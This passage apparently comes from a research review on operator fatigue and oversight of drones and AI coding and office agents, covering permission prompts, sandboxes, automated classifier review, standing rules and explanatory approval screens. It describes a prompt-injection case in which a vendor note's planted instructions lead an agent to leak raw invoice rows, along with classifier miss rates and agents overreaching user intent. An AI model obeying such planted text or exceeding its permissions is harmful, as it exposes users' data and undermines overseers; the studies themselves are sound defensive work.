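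The "single human" commander had help from other people, who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, managed the software that relayed the commander's instructions and passed on messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided its work among five roles, including a commander who did not directly command the swarm, a swarm operator and a swarm health engineer. On the morning with the visitors, the commander deployed 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, and the total passed 100 only after the team added simulated ones.

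Unlike most studies of drone operators, this study recorded fatigue separately from workload. On 16 November, the second commander's fatigue rating rose from 2 to 5 in two hours, while her estimated workload fell from about 54 to 45. Her fatigue rating rose by the same amount the next day. Long working days probably contributed to her fatigue. The team averaged 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, and commanders often went back to developing the system after a short break.

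It is unclear whether this fatigue affected the commanders' work. They completed their missions, often in strong wind or with failing equipment, but Adams and colleagues do not report how many hazards or stalled robots the commanders missed early and late in a shift, so the decline-over-time test cannot be applied. The commanders had also built the system and used it every week, so they may have tired less than newly trained operators would.

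The exercise also did not compare any remedies. The number of robots and the length of shifts varied with the weather, the equipment and the military's plans, and nobody assigned commanders to different limits or rest schedules. The closest it came to a test was the last shift, when the two commanders divided the town between them. The first commander had no overload and said that sharing had lowered his workload. The second said it had raised hers, because she had to coordinate with him and work out which of them had caused what. The researchers did not measure her workload during that shift.

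The second commander's simpler suggestion for shifts of more than three hours was to sit down. She preferred to work standing up but was physically tired by the end, and she thought sitting would not have made her work any worse.

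## Fewer permission requests from software agents

A coding or office agent can interrupt its operator dozens of times during one task, so limiting permission requests may be more useful for these agents than the rules usually set for drone operators, which cover the number of vehicles, working hours or rest. Software companies have cut requests heavily since 2025, partly in response to approval fatigue. In 2026, researchers began to test whether operators who get fewer requests let fewer harmful actions through.

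### How an agent asks permission

In a coding agent, a language model proposes actions, and a surrounding program, the harness, checks each action against its settings before running it and returns the result to the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle, which can repeat hundreds of times in a session. If the settings neither allow nor forbid an action, the harness pauses the agent and shows the operator a request. The operator can usually allow the action once, allow that kind of action from then on, or refuse.

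Settings work better for file edits than for shell commands, the typed instructions that start programs or delete folders. The harness can identify which file an edit will change, but it can only compare a shell command's wording with a list of patterns, and commands with different wording can have the same effect. Companies also differ on which actions need permission. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, three requested permission before editing a file in the project.

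Office agents use separate tools for email, calendars and files, and the operator either approves each use or permanently allows the tool. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, point out that permanent permission covers every later use of the tool. An operator who permanently allows an email tool so that it can send a brochure has also allowed it to send any attachment to anyone.

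*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems on the market in April 2026. Of these, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written rules. According to the paper, reworking a program's login code can produce dozens of approval requests, one for each file change or command.

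Operators approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of them, and the company later put the figure at 97%. This doesn't prove that operators are tired or careless, because most requests are harmless and an attentive person would approve them too. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more telling. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they are thinking about the question. But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to revise it, and a plan can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous.

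### Sandboxes and automated review

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on whatever the agent runs. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. The sandbox needs both limits, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys, and one with unrestricted access to files could undo the network limit. The operator gets a permission request only when the agent tries to go beyond these limits.

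Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Anthropic doesn't report how many people or sessions the figure covers, how many harmful actions its employees stopped before and after the change, or whether they read the remaining requests more carefully.

A sandbox can be worth having even if it does not reduce fatigue. It protects files outside the project even when the operator has stopped reading permission requests, unless she approves an exception. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 42% of the cases with known scope, the harm reached beyond the project. In the rest, the harm stayed inside the project, where a sandbox offers little protection.

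In automated review, a second model decides whether to allow an agent's action, instead of the operator. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which searches, file reading and edits inside the project run without any check, since the programmer can inspect and reverse edits later. Most other actions go to the second model, a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence it. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders only those. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the operator has to step in.

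Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of those changes.

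This type of error supports Wang and colleagues, who argue that people must stay involved because instructions leave out much of what the user would permit, and no model can recover what was left out. An operator can supply the missing information, but only if she reads the request. Anthropic says that automated review does not replace careful human review of high-stakes work. Even so, it has expanded the use of auto mode quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a preview in March. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would use it unless the user had chosen otherwise.

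Another approach is a research prototype by Zhong and colleagues, a file system that lets the agent work freely and holds its changes for one review at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed fewer interactions with the user. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight; in the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. The operator makes one large decision instead of many small ones, but may have to make it when she is most tired.

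### Why operators switch approvals off

Many operators have reduced the requests themselves. Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands. For 5%, the rule allowed every command, and for another 43% it covered a whole programming language such as Python, which allows almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

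When Li and colleagues asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away, and only 3 said they read requests carefully. Sandboxes can add to the irritation because they sometimes block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and many harnesses then ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests of this kind lead users to disable the sandbox.

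People also stop checking agents for reasons other than fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. A programmer may bypass approvals because she has a deadline or is working on a disposable copy where a mistake would do no harm. Anthropic's usage figures cannot separate these cases from fatigue.

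Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference. If a program offered a permanent rule after ten approvals in a row, a tired operator who had stopped reading after the third could grant a lasting permission without having read most of the requests it was based on.

Anthropic found that experienced users let actions run automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They have replaced approving actions with monitoring the agent, which exposes them to the vigilance decrement instead. Anthropic acknowledges that this approach requires users to notice when an agent is going wrong, and that it is likely to work much less well when they supervise several agents.

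### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If every request tires the operator a little, asking about every action could be less safe than asking about only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this possibility by simulating the review of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to be difficult. Turan labelled 42 of them safe and 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Software scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

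The reviewer's reliability after *l* requests is

*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests she can handle before she starts to tire. With *C* = 25, she judges the first 25 perfectly. After 45 requests she is 20 over capacity, so

*r*(45) = 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6

After 65 she is 40 over, so

*r*(65) = 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2

This is the lowest value the formula allows. From then on, she approves four in five of the dangerous actions she sees.

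Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions that it was safest to send to the reviewer.

| Capacity *C* | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran when she reviewed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When a reviewer with a capacity of 25 received 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when she received every action. She did better with fewer requests because the software had removed mostly safe actions, so more of the dangerous ones reached her before she tired.

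Removing requests at random would not have helped, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five of the dangerous actions she is asked about. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the sequence, her average reliability is just under 50% over all 125 requests and about 65% over 80. By this rough calculation, cutting the requests to 80 is safer only if the software lets through fewer than about a quarter of the dangerous actions without asking her. Removing 45 of the 125 requests at random would let through 36% of the dangerous actions.

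Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The finding that asking less can be safer follows from that assumption, as the paper acknowledges. The simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh, tires with each request regardless of the time between them, and never recovers, so the model cannot represent the effect of a break. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, whereas nearly all real requests are harmless. One person labelled the actions. When Turan had a language model label them in three roles, including a cautious reviewer and a pragmatic one, the labels agreed only moderately.

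### A measured decline in catching dangerous commands

Two months later, Anthropic published an empirical counterpart to Turan's curve. A research company had 1,053 paid testers supervise Claude Code in a test environment. Once per session, the company replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could do no damage because only the on-screen text changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

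The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the automated classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier would have allowed only six of the commands that testers refused. The testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This fits the direction of Turan's curve but not its starting point. The reviewer in the model starts with a 100% detection rate, and nearly all her misses come from fatigue. In Anthropic's data, people missed five in six dangerous commands while still fairly fresh. Eliminating the decline would have raised their overall detection rate only from 13.6% to about 17%, so most of the misses had causes other than fatigue built up during the session. Testers may have arrived with a habit of approving requests, lacked the knowledge to recognize the danger, or seen no reason to worry about a project that wasn't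 theirs.

The decline itself is also uncertain because each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through more than 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the late group or how the research company chose when to show each command. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless requests, which leaves unclear whether they became less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or more reluctant to object.

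Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the experiment did not test whether fewer requests make people more careful. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

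### Yan's experiment with standing rules

Standing rules let operators decide in advance which kinds of action need a permission request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested them with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and other errands. Eleven actions were part of the task, and the other seven went beyond it (overreach), such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

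One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model allowed eight actions in advance and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

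| Measure | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions that led to a request | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Share of those requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach actions that ran | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

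Standing rules cut permission requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but after statistical adjustment they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups let most of the necessary actions through and reported similarly high levels of control, so those with standing rules did not feel less protected.

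The rules settled few requests in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules (81%) and "never" for only 16. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate requests in that category, but only ten of 35 people chose it. They could not have known this when they wrote the rule, and they probably thought it prudent to keep the choice open.

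But when the assistant asked, participants usually said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran under standing rules, and the other 15 ran automatically. For each of the seven actions, people approved a larger share of requests under standing rules than in either other group. They approved 74% of requests to read private messages, compared with 35% in the group that was asked about every action.

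Yan could not determine why. Selection cannot explain the overall result. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so removed their own refusals from the count, but overreaching actions ran more often even when the automatically blocked ones are included. Participants who had written an "ask" rule may have felt they had already done the careful part. The rules may also have drawn attention to the type of action, such as spending money, and away from whether the task required it. The experiment did not test either idea.

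The study provides little evidence about fatigue. Participants spent about 11 minutes on it, including about two on permissions. They supervised one agent in a scripted day, with no real money or data at risk. Yan did not measure fatigue or compare early decisions with late ones, so the decline-over-time test cannot be applied.

Recruitment is another weakness. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone because it was small. This later round supplied 19 of that group's 35 people. When Yan repeated the analysis without them, the gap was 25 points instead of 20, so the extra recruits did not create it. But with only 16 people left in the group, the uncertainty was large, from about 10 to 40 points.

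An assistant can also overreach without making an error. Among people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, and many of them may have welcomed the call.

### Narrower rules in the Conleash study

Yan's categories were broad, and people may be more willing to set narrower rules. Li and colleagues built a program called Conleash that offers such rules when an agent requests permission. When an agent tries to search a folder of sales documents, the operator can allow all future searches in that folder. If the agent later tries to search her whole home directory, Conleash prompts her again. To set the limits of a rule, it describes each action by where the information comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action changes.

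The same 16 people who described their approval habits tried Conleash and an ordinary permission screen, completing three tasks with each. They chose a form of "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% on the ordinary screen, where that option covered the whole tool. Conleash let 41.9% of the agents' actions run without a request because they fell within boundaries the participants had already set. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred Conleash, and one had no preference.

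Li and colleagues' participants therefore seem to have committed themselves more readily than Yan's, who settled only 19% of their rules in advance. The comparison is loose, because Li and colleagues counted decisions about specific requests, while Yan counted general rules. Li and colleagues' participants also already used AI agents, while Yan's came from outside the software industry. Still, deciding about one folder that an agent needs now is easier than deciding about every private document it might ever need.

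The main results of the Conleash study show which options participants chose and how many actions ran without a request. They do not show that participants stopped more harmful actions. In a separate test without participants, Conleash detected 278 of 291 boundary crossings in recordings of real work, while Claude Code's automated review stopped six. That test favours Conleash because Li and colleagues defined a crossing in the terms the program was built to detect, and they acknowledge that automated review has a different purpose. Detecting a crossing also only produces another request, and Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

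### How fewer requests can help in the model and fail in the experiment

The share of harmful actions that run depends on two routes, because some run without a request and others run after the operator approves them:

share that runs = *a* + *q* × *p*

Here *a* is the share that runs automatically, *q* is the share that leads to a request, and *p* is the operator's approval rate for those requests. In Turan's model, sending fewer requests raises *a* slightly, because the software misses some dangerous actions, but lowers *p* by more, because the operator is less tired. Only the number of requests affects the operator's answers in the model.

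In Yan's experiment, the method of reducing requests coincided with a change in the answers. With standing rules, *a* was 6% and *q* was 81%, so the rules themselves let little through. But *p* was 67%, against 40% for people who approved every action, which gives

0.06 + 0.81 × 0.67 ≈ 0.60

People with standing rules would have had to approve no more than about 42% of these requests to do as well as people who were asked to approve every action.

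The experiment also involved too few requests for fatigue to have much effect. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is still fully reliable after 18 requests, so cutting them to 11 would bring no benefit. Even with a capacity of 10, the reviewer is 84% reliable after 18 requests. The two results are therefore compatible. Any harm from the rules appeared within minutes, while relief from fatigue might take dozens of requests, and nobody has run the experiment long enough to compare them.

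The way a system reduces requests also matters more than the number it removes. A sandbox reduces them by restricting what the agent can damage, and automated review does so by blocking some actions. An "ask" rule leaves the decision with the operator. Suppose sandboxing cuts a programmer's requests from 100 a day to 16. If detection declines because of the number of requests, she would continue to catch close to 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did early on, instead of the 5% they caught later. She would still approve about five in every six dangerous commands.

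## Approval screens that explain an agent's action

Reducing approval requests helps little if the operator cannot tell what the remaining ones would do. In 31 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, a request to run the script setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. According to Wang and colleagues, some products now explain the action. Gemini CLI explains why a command is risky, and GitHub Copilot's agent mode shows a summary with details on demand.

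If the agent's own model writes the explanation, it can describe a dangerous command in calm, reasonable terms. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends showing the harness's own warning before the agent's explanation. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a screen that does not use the agent's account at all and instead connects the action to what the user originally allowed.

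### A harmless-looking request that breaks a rule

In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, which lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then requests permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

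The operator has to connect three facts to notice the problem: she allowed only totals to leave the company, the agent built report.csv from raw rows several steps earlier, and report.csv is the file now waiting to be sent. An ordinary prompt shows only the third. Hossain and colleagues call this kind of problem a cumulative violation because it can be seen only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

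Operators have a similar difficulty when they refuse a request. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit.

### Four screens and twelve decisions

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, each person judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Some requests came at the end of workflows with as many as 12 steps.

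| Screen | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Short description | A brief description of the action |
| Exact call | The precise details of the action as well, such as the file and the recipient |
| Chronological log | Also the user's original instructions and all the recorded steps, in time order |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, arranged around the combined effect of the action |

The consequence screen shows the operator's restriction at the top. Below it, the history of the file appears beside the exact transfer awaiting approval. A statement just above the buttons describes their combined effect, which roughly matches level 3 of the SAT model. In the invoice example, the operator reads that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. She can open the steps that support the statement. The screen never labels the action a violation, so she still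 has to compare the effect with her restriction.

The facts come from a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls. When the agent reads inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and writes a new file *z*′, the monitor applies the rule

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

where *L* is the set of sources that a file may contain. The new file keeps every source of every input, even if the agent used only part of one. This can overstate what the file contains, but it prevents a sensitive source from silently dropping out of the record.

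| Measure | Short description | Exact call | Chronological log | Consequence screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 45.0% | 56.7% | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
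| Error in stated confidence (Brier score) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, so lower is better. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25.

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Participants with the log refused 22.5 percentage points more of the unsafe requests than those with the short description, and the consequence screen added another 8.3 points. With 20 people per screen, the second gain could be due to chance. After statistical adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log (95% interval from 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher). The intervals for legitimate approvals (1.7 points lower, from 10.9 lower to 7.5 higher) and comprehension (5.1 points higher, from 4.1 lower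 to 14.8 higher) also include zero. Only the time saving of 5.4 seconds per decision is distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

A larger experiment could settle the matter. If the true difference is about 8 points, a standard calculation suggests the experiment would need roughly 455 unsafe requests per screen, and so about 76 people instead of 20, to have a good chance of detecting it. It would actually need more people than that, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

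The screens also made participants more willing to refuse requests. Signal detection formulas applied to the pooled results give a sensitivity of about 1.3 with the short description, 1.6 with the log and 1.8 with the consequence screen. The criterion falls from about 0.75 to 0.35 and then to 0.2. Participants with more information were therefore better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, but part of the drop in unsafe approvals came from a greater willingness to refuse any request. That willingness was appropriate in this experiment, where half the requests were unsafe, but it would be a much bigger problem in an office where nearly every request is harmless.

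### Where the consequence screen failed

The consequence screen brought no improvement for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen, the log and the consequence screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed when data passes through several files. But 30 requests per screen are too few to show whether the consequence screen helps in these cases, since an 8-point improvement would have meant only two or three fewer approvals.

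The screen is designed for cumulative violations, where unsafe approvals fell from 29 of 80 with the log to 22 of 80 with the screen. For local violations, which operators can identify without reconstructing earlier steps, unsafe approvals fell by nearly as many percentage points, from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40. If the screen does work, quoting the restriction prominently may therefore matter as much as connecting the steps.

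Participants also saw only accurate statements. In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, including 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. With incomplete records of the agent's actions, it detected only 51 of those 80. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could make people rely on it too much, and propose testing deliberately wrong summaries next.

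An earlier experiment suggests this risk is real. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a large technology company judge answers from a web-browsing agent. Half the answers came with the usual record of the agent's steps, and the rest with a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and put a green tick beside each one the agent had apparently met. The employees judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the redesigned display and 35 of 48 without it. They also seemed to find errors faster with it, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

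The ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a tick could appear beside a requirement the agent had failed to meet. Hossain and colleagues' screen avoids this by showing recorded events and letting the operator judge them. This may be why operators' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with that screen than with the log.

The monitor can also block actions by itself. In tests with two agents, it blocked every action that it classed as a violation or could not assess. This reduced the number of runs with unauthorized effects from 110 of 240 to 13, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 214 of 240 to 206. Hossain and colleagues suggest that operators are most useful in the cases the monitor cannot decide. If operators reviewed only those cases, they would receive fewer requests, but the requests would be harder on average.

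### Confident operators who missed silent defects

Better evidence on the screen helps only if people would not have found it themselves. In one experiment, 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026, *Looks Fine to Me*, cited in Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

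Each participant used the agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing the code over.

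Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, so asking operators how confident they were would not have identified the failures.

In one task, the agent had to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. A useful check would be to enter a charge and an equal refund, which would reveal the error because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal it. Nine of 12 people fixed this defect, but only one of 12 fixed another, in which the code merged two classes when one started exactly as the other ended.

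Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of them were idle. In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic, which accounts for about half of the missed defects. In five others, participants tested a plausible risk that was not the problem. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognize it. Wang, Wen and colleagues' explanation is therefore correct but incomplete. A display that supplied the right evidence might have helped participants who ran generic checks, but people can also misread the right evidence.

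The consequence screen would not have supplied it here, because its monitor traces where data came from and where it is going, and the gym's billing code sent no data to the wrong place. An explanation for this kind of error would have to identify which requirements the tests did not check. Dissanayake and colleagues proposed such displays but did not test one.

The experiment also suggests that scrutiny can change quickly for reasons other than tiredness. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single success is enough to make people relax, and operators of reliable agents see long runs of successes.

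### Better judgement, less effort and slower decline

An explanatory screen could improve an operator's judgement while she is fresh, reduce the effort of each decision, or keep her judgement from declining as requests accumulate. Only the third effect would make it a remedy for fatigue under the decline-over-time test.

The evidence is strongest that explanatory screens improve judgement compared with the short description. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 24%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, Hossain and colleagues do not state whether they assigned people to screens at random, and they did not register their analysis in advance. It is also unclear whether arranging the facts helps more than just showing them.

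The screen saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log and left workload almost unchanged, but it doubled the decision time and raised workload by nearly 16 points compared with the short description. The programmer who answers sixty requests by eleven would spend about 33 minutes on them with the screen, instead of 16 with the short description. She could manage this more easily if a sandbox had already removed most of the requests.

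Research on reading code supports the same conclusion. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased workload for programmers of all experience levels, because they had to understand the code and compare the AI's output with their own understanding. Some extra effort is worthwhile, though. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

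Twelve decisions can show almost nothing about whether reviewers get worse over time. At the median speed, they take less than seven minutes with the consequence screen, and the whole session lasted about 20 minutes. In Turan's model, even a reviewer with a capacity of 10 requests is 96% reliable after 12. Hossain and colleagues measured workload once, at the end, and did not measure fatigue. Their statistical model accounted for the order of the requests, but they did not report whether decisions worsened over the session, or worsened less with one screen than another.

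Splitting the existing data into early and late decisions would not help much, because each half would contain about 60 unsafe requests per screen. Even if every decision were independent, the difference between two screens' declines would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so only a very large effect could be detected.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment cannot fill the gap, because feedback and practice could easily have hidden any tiredness. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, but they saw their results between rounds, and one said that failing a task had led to more thorough checking. Measures of physiological arousal fell gradually over the same session. Taken alone, that decline would have looked like fatigue, even though participants were fixing more defects.

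There seems to be no direct test of whether an explanatory approval screen slows the decline in judgement. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to define what such a test should measure. It divides the effect of a decision aid at time *t* into two parts:

τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

Here δₜ is the immediate effect of the aid, and Δₜ is the change that comes from repeated exposure to it, or habituation. At the first decision there has been no exposure, so the change in the aid's benefit over a shift is

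τ(end) − τ(start) = [δ(end) − δ(start)] + Δ(end)

The aid slows the decline only if this sum is positive. Suppose a consequence screen raises a fresh operator's detection by 8 points. A tired operator seeing it for the first time might gain 15, because she needs the help more. If habituation takes away 10, the benefit at the end of the shift is only 5. She would still detect more than an operator without the screen, but her detection would have fallen by 3 points more over the shift. If habituation takes away only 2, the benefit grows to 13 and her detection falls by 5 points less than it would without the screen.

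Habituation could well be substantial. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compares earlier and later reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers, who completed a median of 17 reviews each. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become careless, but the code may also have improved, and they may have learned what to expect. Reviews also took longer to complete, perhaps because of a backlog. Without knowing which faults the code contained, nobody can tell whether the reviewers missed more of them.

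Warnings that explain a risk can lose their effect too. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial of real-time risk warnings for chatbot users, cites earlier research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. Every participant in the trial had the period without visible warnings first, so changes in their tasks or growing awareness of the risks could also explain differences between the two periods. The paper recommends limiting redundant warnings and running longer trials in everyday use to find out whether people still pay attention to the useful ones after the novelty wears off.

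## Dashboards for supervising several coding agents at once

A good approval screen helps an operator handle a single request, but an operator supervising four agents also has to know which of them needs her. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft Research and Columbia University, describe a tool for this in *ParallelPilot*. They interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, built the tool around those developers' habits, and tested it in an experiment with 16 developers.

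### How developers run several agents

The 14 interviewees all worked in one research organization, half of them as PhD interns. They estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several agent sessions running, 49% with one session and 6% without AI. Most ran two to four sessions at a time, and eight usually ran three.

The developers typically started another session because they were waiting for the first one to finish. One recalled the old joke about programmers idling while their code compiles, and said that with five or six agents running there was no idle time left. This could increase fatigue, because short breaks can reduce the vigilance decrement and a developer who fills every wait with another agent gets fewer of them. The capacity formula for drone operators doesn't account for these breaks either, since it counts all the time an agent runs unattended as available for other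 agents.

All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. One said that running different features side by side would leave your brain "fried quickly", and another called the work "a little more tiring". These remarks are the closest the paper comes to evidence about fatigue.

Long and colleagues sort the developers' coping strategies into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. Before starting, developers broke the work into pieces and wrote instructions for each agent. Eleven of them divided the work so that agents would not edit the same code. One who misjudged the division found that reconciling the overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Seven kept text files recording what each session had done, and ten arranged their screens to see every session at a glance.

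They still missed events, most consistently agents' questions and errors, which can leave an agent stuck until someone responds.

### A planner, a log and a dashboard

ParallelPilot runs alongside a developer's existing tools and has three parts. In the planner, the developer pastes in tickets (short descriptions of the changes to make) and attaches the code. A language model looks for tasks that should not run at the same time because one needs the other's result or because both would change the same file. In the paper's example, two changes to a support website both affect a file called tickets.py, so the planner schedules them one after the other. The planner also draws the dependencies as a graph and proposes a timeline, with three agents by default, which the developer can change.

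The log saves each session at three levels of detail: the full record, a summary of changes and decisions, and a one-line update. A developer who returns to a session after an interruption can read the summary instead of the full record.

The dashboard shows a card for each task under "Done", "Running Now" or "Next". A card turns yellow and blinks if its agent has asked a question, hit an error or been inactive for a long time. It turns green when the agent reports that it has finished, and the developer then has to inspect and confirm the result. The developer answers questions and corrects agents in each agent's own window.

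The dashboard mainly shows what the SAT model calls level 1 information, which is each agent's current state and task. Its one-line updates give little of the reasoning that helped operators judge plans in the drone experiments, although the log's summaries include some of the agents' decisions.

### The experiment with 16 developers

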